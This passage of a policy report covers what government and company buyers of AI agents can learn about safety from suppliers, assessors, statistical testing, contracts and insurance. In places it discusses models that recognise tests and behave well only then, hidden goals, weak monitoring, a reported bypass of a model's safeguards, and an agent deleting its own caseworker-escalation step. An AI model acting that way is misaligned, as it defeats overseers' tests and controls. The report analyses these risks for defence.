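This ranking suits questions about the agency's own system. But a good outside assessor may know more than the agency's testers about whether a model hides its aims, because the assessor has seen the developer's internal results.

### What suppliers disclose about themselves

The GovAI Coalition's fact sheet, which many American cities use, contains 23 open-ended questions for suppliers about their AI. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines 39 completed sheets. Two of the researchers used a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology to score the answers from 1 to 3 for how much they disclosed, and settled disagreements by discussion.

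Suppliers did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 sheets getting the top score. 22 sheets got the lowest score for training data, and one supplier wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". 21 sheets gave no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a way of measuring performance. Another sheet reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test. None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset, so a city could not easily compare one product with another.

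The researchers also interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public bodies. The coalition lists completed sheets in a searchable registry. Some suppliers treated their sheets as advertisements, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its sheet. Others worried about competitors and legal risk. The coalition mainly checks that a sheet is complete and leaves each government to judge the answers.

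The scores measure disclosure, so a supplier with excellent test results may score poorly because it kept them private. The researchers also worked closely with the coalition as volunteers, although their findings were unfavorable to its fact sheet. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using a sheet to start a conversation. If a supplier writes that people oversee its agent, the agency can ask who they are, how many actions they review and what happened the last time one of them told it to stop. It can also ask for the answers in confidence, which gives the supplier one less reason to be vague.

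A supplier that builds on someone else's model may not know the answers. The agency can then consult the developer's safety framework, which is its policy on dangerous capabilities. In 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. A company that combined the best practices of all 12 would have scored 54%, three times the median, so most could improve by adopting practices already in use.

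All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audit. On loss of control, most described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards. But the scores cover only what companies wrote, and their practice may be better or worse. The scores also depend more on whether a commitment exists than on how good it is, so an agency shouldn't treat a supplier with 34% as twice as safe as one with 17%. Companies also revise these policies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a new threshold for the automation of AI research among the changes since its previous report.

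California can now fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The fine may even encourage developers to write vaguer frameworks, since vague promises are hard to break. A buyer that needs a particular safeguard should put it in the contract.

### What defence contractors signed

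An attestation carries more weight than a fact sheet because a false one can have legal consequences, but it does not guarantee compliance. The US Defense Department first let its suppliers attest to their own cybersecurity, as Schoemaker (2024) explains in *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A 2019 audit of nine contractors found that they had not implemented many of the required controls, including some of the most basic.

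The department then introduced three levels of assessment: self-assessment, a government review of the supplier's security plan, and an inspection on site. Problems continued. In a 2022 survey of 300 defence suppliers, 70% claimed to comply on the strength of a self-assessment, but only 13% met the minimum requirements. Even if every compliant supplier was among those claiming compliance, about four claims in five were wrong:

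(70 − 13) ÷ 70 = 81%

Some of these suppliers may have lied, but others probably misunderstood the rules. The same could easily happen with AI, where fewer people know what a requirement involves.

The department's answer was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which outside assessors would inspect suppliers before they could win certain contracts. The first version would have sent assessors to 221,286 suppliers. After protests about the burden, the department cut the number to 78,085. Schoemaker gives the annual cost per company as about $14,300 for a self-assessment and $37,000 for an outside assessment and certificate. For roughly 80,000 companies, the difference comes to:

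80,000 × ($37,000 − $14,300) = about $1.8 billion a year

That figure leaves out the cost of the security measures themselves. Frank Kendall, who later became Secretary of the Air Force, also objected that private assessors would be deciding who could bid for government work. The government's scheme for approving cloud services avoids this problem because an outside auditor examines the service and writes a report, but a government official decides whether to approve it. Schoemaker recommends the same arrangement for AI, with audits only for riskier systems. He expects it to be manageable because the auditor would examine a single product instead of a whole company.

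Events since then have been less encouraging for certification. The department completed the CMMC rule in October 2024 and planned to start requiring outside assessments on 10 November 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Host (2026) reported in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* that there were only around 100 assessors in May 2026. That is one for every 800 companies, and experts told Host that the programme needed thousands.

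On 13 July the department suspended the requirement and began a 60-day review (Wakeman 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*). Suppliers must still put 110 security controls in place and report incidents. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* explains that the department now relies on self-assessments and a limited number of government-led checks.

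The review drew more than 1,100 responses, and over half supported the suspension, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said she wanted a scheme that depended less on assessments at a single point in time. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes by late October.

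The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, told the department that self-attestation had failed and that nothing could replace outside verification. It has an interest in saying so, but the 2019 audit and the 2022 survey support its first claim. The department relented because of the cost and burden, without any new evidence that suppliers' own assessments had become reliable.

Davies's complaint about assessing at a single point in time applies even more to AI, because a supplier can replace a model a week after the assessment. The benefits agency could reasonably accept attestations about things the supplier controls and knows, such as which tests it ran on which version, and reserve the right to see the records. An attestation that "the agent fails less than once in 100,000 cases" is weak evidence if nobody has run enough cases to measure the failure rate.

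### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside assessors of AI models are fewer still, and they have nothing like the 110 controls on a cybersecurity assessor's list. METR, one of the best known, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In the August 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. The argument relies on several claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that undetected severe misalignment is very unlikely.

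Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

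A buyer should consider the reason for the verdict as well as the verdict itself. If a model is safe mostly because it isn't capable enough to do great harm, the assurance weakens with each more capable version, and a three-year contract is likely to span several. The verdict also covers only catastrophic risk, so the benefits agency could lose its hypothetical $40 million to an agent whose developer had correctly rated that risk as low.

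The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Still, outsiders would probably never learn of a vetoed review, so published reviews may give too favourable a picture.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was getting more access, similar to an employee's. The company said that evaluators need expertise and must be independent, neither owning shares in the developer nor depending on it financially. The first results came three weeks later in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible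 that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR had extra access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but outside readers benefited little because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors. METR could tell readers about the removal and describe the gaps in general terms. A procurement officer therefore gets a well-informed assessor's conclusion, which is worth having, but can't check the reasoning.

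Better access would not solve everything. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "auditing" AI safety is premature. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may only show that training taught the model to do well on it. An auditor who confirms that a developer ran the test it promised has not shown that the test is a good one.

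### Models the government sees first

The US government can get evidence that no ordinary buyer could. Executive order 14409 (June 2026) set up a voluntary framework under which developers give the government early access to some models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, describes the procedure. A small group of national security officials builds a classified benchmark of how well models can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. A model that reaches a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government asks the developer for access for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" receive it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

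An ordinary purchasing agency may benefit indirectly, because officials could find a dangerous ability and warn the developer before the model goes on sale. But the framework gives the agency almost nothing for its procurement file:

- The agency can't see the benchmark or the model's score.
- The benchmark concerns cyber capabilities, so it doesn't test whether an agent obeys a caseworker.
- Officials examine the model, while the agency buys a product that a contractor has built around it, with its own prompts and permissions.
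- The early access for trusted partners is meant for companies that run critical infrastructure. Without published criteria, a benefits agency can't tell whether it could ever qualify.

Even knowing a model's status would not help a buyer much. A "covered" model has strong cyber capabilities, but that is little evidence of how safely it behaves. A model without the label might be weaker, or its developer might not have taken part.

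The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and one of MITRE's centres, as independent assessors of the evaluation standards. It also proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, after consulting the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. Officials with security clearance would still make the final decision, as they do for cloud services.

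The obvious objection to adding another assessor is that it would take money and time. Liu accepts this but considers it manageable, because these centres already have government contracts, secure buildings and qualified staff. That is plausible for money, but time may be the tighter limit, since the staff have other projects and the government has a model for no more than 30 days. The centres are also only partly independent. They don't take money from the developers they would assess, but they do work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

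Liu objects to the secrecy because, if one official sets the standard and applies it, no outside expert can catch a mistake. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Officials have a good reason to keep the benchmark itself secret, because publishing it could help attackers and would let developers train their models to pass. The proposals would keep it secret while making the government's judgement more reliable and the choice of partners more open, but a purchasing agency still wouldn't see the results. An unclassified note listing which model versions the government had tested, and for what kinds of danger, would help a procurement officer more and would probably reveal little.

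### How much a clean test can prove

The agency's own tests avoid many of these problems, because its staff choose the questions and see all the answers. Their limit is mostly arithmetic. Suppose an agent has a true failure rate of p per trial and the agency runs n independent trials. The chance that the agent passes all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, statisticians look for the p at which this chance falls to 5%:

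(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the 95% upper bound. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty series of tests would show no failures. The table applies this bound to an agent that handles 1,000 cases a day, 250 days a year, counting each case as one trial.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 7,500 |
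| 1,000 | 0.3% | 750 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 75 |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 | 2.5 |

The agency therefore needs about 300,000 clean trials to show a rate below 1 in 100,000. If the agent fails once, the bound rises to about 4.7 ÷ n, and the agency needs some 470,000 trials to show the same rate. At an assumed ten minutes each, 300,000 trials take 50,000 hours. A hundred copies of the agent working in parallel could finish in three weeks. A large buyer could automate the trials, or several small buyers could share them, but they could not have a caseworker watch each one.

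Even a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 is far too high for the worst failures. At 250,000 cases a year, it would mean 2.5 failures a year, which would cost the agency $100 million if each cost $40 million. If the agency would accept one such failure in 1,000 years, the rate could be no higher than 1 in 250 million, and showing that would take 750 million trials without a failure.

The agency can avoid this problem by limiting the damage a failure can do. If the database rejects unusually large numbers of changes, so that the worst failure costs $40,000, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would cost about $100,000 a year. The agency might accept that cost, and 300,000 trials can support that rate. It would still need evidence that the limit works, but that is much easier to get, because whether the database rejects the extra changes doesn't depend on what the agent is trying to do. Staff can inspect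 the settings and try to exceed the limit from the agent's own account.

### When the agent at work differs from the agent in the test

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real work. Running the same 1,000 cases 300 times doesn't satisfy that assumption, because an agent that fails only when it finds a forgotten account will pass all 300,000 trials if none of the 1,000 cases includes one.

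A model that recognises tests causes a worse problem. Assume that it behaves perfectly whenever it recognises one, and otherwise fails as often as it would at work. If it recognises a share d of the trials, only the rest provide any information, and the bound becomes:

p ≈ 3 ÷ (n × (1 − d))

| Share of trials the model recognises | Upper bound after 300,000 clean trials |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 |
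| 90% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 1,000 |
| All | No bound |

The agency doesn't know d, and developers don't know it well either. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its own risk assessment that its models may be aware of being evaluated more often than it believes. A model can also mistake real systems for a simulation, as Claude Mythos 5 did in the 2026 incidents. The agency can lower d by making its tests look like ordinary work, for instance by adding invented claimants to the normal queue, but it can't show that d is zero.

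Trial results apply only to the version that the agency tested. If the supplier replaces the model, the agency has to start counting trials again from zero, unless someone can show that the change doesn't affect the behaviour in question. New instructions or wider permissions can also make a new count necessary.

Monitoring in use partly makes up for both problems, since every case the agent handles is a trial under real conditions. But a case counts as clean only if somebody would have noticed a failure. Suppose the supplier changes the model every 60 working days, and the agent handles 60,000 cases in that time. If the agency checks them all, they can support a bound of 1 in 20,000. If caseworkers check a random 5%, or 3,000 cases, the bound is only 1 in 1,000. Automatic checks can cover every case for failures that leave a clear trace, such as a change to a record the agent had no reason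 to open.

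## Buying power: what governments and companies can obtain from developers

A benefits agency can run stop tests itself, but only the developer can disclose the results of its own tests for hidden goals, or keep an old model running while the agency tries the new one. To get either, the agency has to offer something the developer wants. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) argues that procurement, insurance, audits and investors' checks can make developers more careful by tying safety to money, but it doesn't claim that markets alone can protect society.

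The argument that purchasing can reduce catastrophic risk has four premises:

- Buyers matter enough to developers.
- Buyers can agree on what to ask for.
- Developers will accept the conditions rather than lose the customer.
- The resulting practices spread to customers who never asked for them.

Without that spread, a careful agency would be safer from its own agent but just as exposed to everyone else's.

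A developer that weighs only costs and benefits will accept a condition if:

n × m + A + R > C

Here n is the number of buyers who insist on the same condition, and m is the profit the developer would lose per buyer by refusing. A is the value of access, such as a route to other government customers, R is the value to the developer's reputation, and C is the cost of meeting the condition. Suppose a reliable cut-off costs $5 million to build and each agency's order brings $400,000 in profit. Leaving access and reputation aside, it would take 13 agencies to persuade the developer, because their orders would together bring $5.2 million in profit. If each of the 13 asks for a different cut-off, the developer has no reason to build any of them.

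### Federal spending and one developer's revenue

The US government may have less buying power with AI developers than the potential value of its contracts suggests. Its AI contracts had a potential value of $91.8 billion in 2026, according to Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, a Brookings Institution report. That figure assumes that agencies use every option in every contract, and they have legally committed only $7.2 billion.

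| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Potential value of federal AI contracts | $91.8 billion |
| Federal AI money committed | $7.2 billion |
| Anthropic's revenue, July to September 2026 | $16.8 billion |
| Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of October 2026 | $81 billion |
| Anthropic's Pentagon contract of July 2025 | $0.2 billion |

The quarterly figure comes from Dina (2026), in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*, and the annualised one from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The comparison is rough, since agencies may spend committed money over several years, but all the money the federal government has committed to AI is less than a tenth of Anthropic's annualised revenue. At its October rate, Anthropic would earn the full value of its Pentagon contract in less than a day.

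Much of the federal money also goes to other companies. Dawson, Denford and Desouza report in *Federal AI Spending in 2026* that Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC lead in total contract value. These firms mostly build systems or give advice, and a developer gets a share only if they use its model. The Defense Department accounts for 98.9% of the potential value, which leaves about $1.1 billion for all other agencies. If the benefits agency spent $2 million a year on Claude, that would be about one forty-thousandth of Anthropic's revenue.

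Federal AI spending grew by 966% between 2024 and 2026. The Brookings report gives a 2024 base of $355 million, but that growth rate fits only the $675 million base given in another account. Developers are also growing quickly. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by $10 billion in October, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026). So the government probably can't rely on the size of its budget to win safety terms from the largest developers. It might do better with smaller ones, or by offering access and prestige.

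### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The hardest test of government buying power came in early 2026, when the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to accept new contract wording. Anthropic had signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the chronology from a later court opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept it, and on 26 February the company refused.

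The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*, Willkie, 2026). In early March the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk. It was the first American company to receive that designation, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

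Anthropic sued in two federal courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. Rita Lin, a judge in California, sided with the company in March. In August she found the government's actions "illegal and baseless" (Alder, 2026, *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*). She also called the designation unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

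In April, the appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk while the case continued. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the military's need for AI during a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 25 September, it ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. The majority said the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it performing authorised functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

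So the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but other agencies can buy it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The petition was still pending in late November, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant it.

The federal government never acted as a single buyer. *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (Alder, 2026) reports that in September a Pentagon official said Anthropic was still a designated risk, shortly after the Commerce Secretary had described the company and the president as "in tune". *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that GSA announced a 40% discount on Claude for federal agencies on 27 October. If departments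 under one president can't agree whether to buy from a company, several governments will find it harder still to agree on detailed safety conditions.

The GSA deal is also evidence on whether developers will leave a market rather than accept a buyer's terms. It came eight days after GSA's AI clause took effect, so the clause had not driven Anthropic out of the federal market. However, GSA had already softened the clause after industry objections. A developer may accept duties to report and keep records but refuse a term that would change what its model is for.

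### What the contract was worth beyond the money

The dispute also shows that a government contract can affect a developer's access and reputation beyond the value of the contract itself. A developer that loses a government customer can also lose companies that sell to the government. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026) reports that in May the design software company Figma, which had built AI features for its federal products on Claude, warned investors that it could lose sales if the government barred Anthropic and Figma found no suitable replacement. Industry associations took the threat seriously enough to file a brief supporting Anthropic in court, TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026).

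The dispute helped Anthropic's reputation with the public. Booth notes that Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store on 28 February, two days after the company's refusal. Nobody can say how much Anthropic would have earned without the dispute, but its revenue shows no sign of lasting damage. The Pentagon applied more pressure than any ordinary buyer could, including a threat to the company's other government business, and still didn't get the term it wanted.

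### Using the same power to loosen restrictions

The Pentagon was using its buying power to remove a restriction. This complicates the hope that purchasing will make AI safer, because a buyer strong enough to insist on a cut-off can also insist that a model help with autonomous weapons.

The Pentagon had a serious argument. AFPI, an advocacy group that supported the government in court, says a supplier can't expect to be embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Unlike Anthropic's managers, elected officials answer to voters for how they wage war. A military that relies on a model also has good reason to worry that its supplier can change the model. During the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

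But that argument supports buying from somebody else, and the government went much further. At the same hearing, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach". Anthropic says in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). If other developers conclude that they can lose all their federal business by limiting use, some may drop those limits before anyone asks them to.

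The wording spread. Hegseth's January instruction called for "any lawful use", and GSA's March draft for civilian agencies included a licence for "any lawful Government purpose", though GSA later cut this back. This is some of the clearest evidence from 2026 that one buyer's terms can reach another's contracts, and in this case the term weakened a safeguard. Practices also spread from companies to government. Wilkinson reports that usage-based pricing became common among companies before federal agencies adopted it.

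### Nineteen days without two models

On 12 June the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models without using the government's buying power. It barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released days earlier. Anthropic said this forced it to withdraw both models from all users, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Officials were concerned that Amazon's security researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and could use the model to look for flaws in software.

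Fable 5 returned to general use on 1 July, but Mythos 5 returned only for American organisations that the government had approved. The news site Nextgov covered the decision in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026). It had also reported that parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5 during the Pentagon dispute.

Few customers can have depended on models that were a few days old. The same interruption would do more damage in a mature system. An agent that handles 1,000 cases every working day would leave about 12,000 for somebody else to process.

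A contract gives an agency little protection if government action stops its supplier from running a model. Standard federal terms excuse a contractor whose failure to perform results from an act of government. GSA's clause provides for an overlap between model versions, but that works only if the supplier is still allowed to run the old one. The agency therefore needs a substitute it has already tested, or enough staff to do the work by hand.

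An agency would have needed a different substitute in each episode. In June it could have switched to an older Claude model. After the February order it would have needed another developer, because the order covered everything Anthropic made. Even a rival's newest model might not have been available, since OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, also in June, at the administration's request. The safest substitute is probably an older model from a different company, which also takes the most work to prepare because the agency has to repeat all its tests on it.

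Foreign buyers had more reason to worry, because the order was aimed at foreign nationals. Fortune (2026) quotes a commentator who expected a settlement within 48 hours and a repeat six weeks later, and who thought foreign customters might turn to suppliers in their own countries. No settlement came within 48 hours. Three days after the order, the British government published its Transformation Economy scenario, in which Britain becomes more dependent on the United States.

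### What a company's review can change

A company buying AI usually starts by reviewing the supplier. Its security staff send questions and read audit reports, its lawyers look at the terms, and a manager decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The review can stop a purchase or limit what the product is allowed to access, but it seldom changes the product. At the end of October, 11,900 customers were each paying Anthropic more than $100,000 a year. Anthropic currently takes in $100,000 about every 40 seconds, so a customer spending that much a year will generally have to accept the standard terms or go elsewhere.

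Some companies have more influence. The Amazon researchers' report led to the withdrawal of two models, by way of the Commerce Department. But few customers could have that effect, because Amazon is Anthropic's main cloud provider and has skilled security researchers. An ordinary company would have more influence if its trade body negotiated one set of terms for all its members, which would raise n in the formula above.

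Figma's warning suggests asking suppliers which AI model their product depends on and how long they would need to replace it. Many reviews could easily leave this out. A company buying design software, for example, might check Figma's security thoroughly and never ask. Suppliers can answer without revealing trade secrets, and the buyer can then learn whether its other products would fail at the same time.

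### Whether insurers can price the risk

Insurers could succeed where a small buyer can't, because one insurer can set the same conditions for thousands of companies. Tomei and colleagues cite American commercial property, where owners fitted new roofs and made other improvements to get better rates after insurers raised premiums in disaster-prone areas. They also cite cyber insurance, a market they describe as still in its infancy, where insurers charge companies less for good security or refuse to cover those that lack it.

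Some insurers have moved towards excluding AI from their policies. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Since January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A buyer's contract may require the supplier to carry liability insurance, but if the policy excludes AI, it won't cover an agent's mistakes. The buyer therefore needs to read the exclusions as well as the certificate. If the supplier itself promises to cover losses, the buyer can't recover more than the supplier's assets, even when the promise has no limit.

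Other firms are trying to make AI agents insurable. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched in July 2025, combines a standard for agents, AIUC-1, with audits and insurance. An insurer that pays when a certified agent fails has a reason to make the tests demanding, but a business that sells certificates has a reason to issue them. The insurance is too new to have a long record of claims, so it is unclear which motive is stronger.

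The greatest difficulty is that many customers may depend on the same model. Tomei and colleagues express an investor's dislike of risk in a formula that subtracts λ × σ from the expected return. Here σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely results vary, and λ is how much the investor dislikes that variation. An insurer can adapt this to set a price:

premium = expected loss + λ × σ

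Suppose an insurer covers 100 agencies, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $40 million, and uses a λ of 0.5, a value invented for this example. The table compares agents that fail independently with agents that share a model and all fail together.

| | Independent failures | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year, all agencies | $40 million | $40 million |
| Standard deviation | about $40 million | about $400 million |
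| Premium per agency | $0.6 million | $2.4 million |
| Money the insurer needs to pay claims in almost any year | $200 million | $4 billion |

If failures are independent, the chance of more than five losses in a year is about 1 in 2,000, so $200 million is nearly always enough. If one failure would hit every customer at once, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing the full $4 billion. A single customer's application isn't enough to tell which column applies, because the insurer needs to know which model each customer uses.

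An insurance premium doesn't reflect the full harm of a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt the insurer. Suppose an insurer has $10 billion, and an event like CyberChain Reaction, which would cost an estimated $13.3 trillion, has a 0.1% chance of happening each year (a figure invented for illustration). The expected loss to society is $13.3 billion a year. But the insurer can't pay more than $10 billion, so its expected loss is only $10 million a year. A premium based on that figure would give developers less than a thousandth of the incentive that the full harm would justify.

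Tomei and colleagues suggest that catastrophe bonds might help. Investors put up money in advance, and if a specified event occurs, they lose it to the insurer, which uses it to pay claims. This spreads the loss more widely, but investors would still have to set aside money on the scale of the disaster. Many such bonds pay out based on a measured trigger rather than the actual loss, so the payout may not match the loss. Tomei and colleagues give the example of CrowdStrike, whose faulty security update crashed computers around the world in 2024. No policy can compensate people for extinction. Insurance could probably improve controls against losses of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and some of those controls might also help in a catastrophe, but the price of the policy won't reflect that benefit.

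### Cheap models and a strategic warning

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two congressional committees described buyers choosing low prices over long-term security. Their report, by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China, found that American businesses are adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading American systems. It studied Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

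The chairmen compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee warned in 2012 that the equipment threatened American networks, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The carriers kept the savings while taxpayers paid for the removal, so a purchase that made sense for a carrier could still be bad for the country. A company that uses a risky AI model can likewise save money while other people bear most of the danger.

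A model could be harder to remove than a radio mast, because developers can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. The chairmen also warn that the models may behave differently in ways ordinary tests miss, and that some newer licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. They add that China might restrict access to its best models.

The companies also have a good case. Airbnb runs its versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and one handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators that they had not paid any Chinese developer, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The committees accept that running the models in America greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China, and that no American developer offers an open-weight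 model that matches the Chinese ones on price and performance. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no allegation of lawbreaking in the parts of the report it reviewed.

DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 each to run. It estimated that replacing one of them, which it had embedded in a larger system, could take six months. That is a long time in an emergency, but much shorter than the years the chairmen fear replacement would take across the whole economy.

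Open weights also avoid some of the problems with hosted models. A supplier can't withdraw a downloaded model overnight, as Anthropic had to do with a hosted one in June, or make the buyer's test results out of date by updating it. But the buyer gives up most of its bargaining power. A company that downloads a model for free has no payment to withhold from the developer and usually no contract under which to demand the developer's safety tests.

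The chairmen's evidence is weaker on some of the most severe dangers. They cite breaches at South Korean financial institutions in which an attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Even if American companies stopped using such models, attackers could still download them.

The chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, The Record). They also want a national effort to build American open-weight models. Like the federal flood standard, a ban would make contractors pay for the safer option whatever they thought of the danger. A good American alternative would lower that cost, and companies with no federal contracts might then choose it too.

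## A worked example: buying an AI agent under a three-year contract

The benefits agency from the earlier examples is ready to buy its AI agent. The agent will read case files, draft decisions and change its own workflow code, the program that sets the order of its steps and when it passes a case to a caseworker. It will handle 1,000 cases every working day. The supplier wants $4 million a year from 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2029. The agency, the supplier and all the figures about them in this section are invented.

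Real agencies are trying similar products. *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the US tax agency is piloting an agent for "rote" tasks in possible fraud cases. The Department of Veterans Affairs uses AI to help process claims. In *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026), a member of Congress says that some of the department's employees have reported incorrect information from these tools. That complaint is second-hand, but incorrect information is probably the first problem the invented agency would also face.

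### From two scenarios to one office

The programme office starts with Take-Off and Slow Burn from the British scenarios. It asks what would have to be true of this system, in this office, for each scenario to matter. For Take-Off, there are four conditions:

- **The agent runs on a model with hidden goals.** In the scenario, the most capable systems arrive from 2029, and the public gets systems about six months behind them. A commercial agent might therefore run on such a model in the last six months of the contract.
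- **The supplier can switch the agent to that model** without the agency's consent.
- **The agent can reach something that would help it pursue those goals,** such as the payment system or the code that sends cases to a caseworker.
- **Nobody notices.** The Government Office for Science describes people in Take-Off who almost always "rubber-stamp" recommendations that they struggle to understand.

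The agency can't change what a developer has trained into a model, but it can settle the other three conditions before it signs. The supplier's proposal already meets the third. An agent that edits its own workflow code could delete the step that sends a case to a caseworker without breaking into anything. In a US Senate bill that Stix and colleagues quote, loss of control includes cases where a system "alters operational rules or safety constraints without authorization", so a clumsy edit could qualify even if the agent had no hidden goal.

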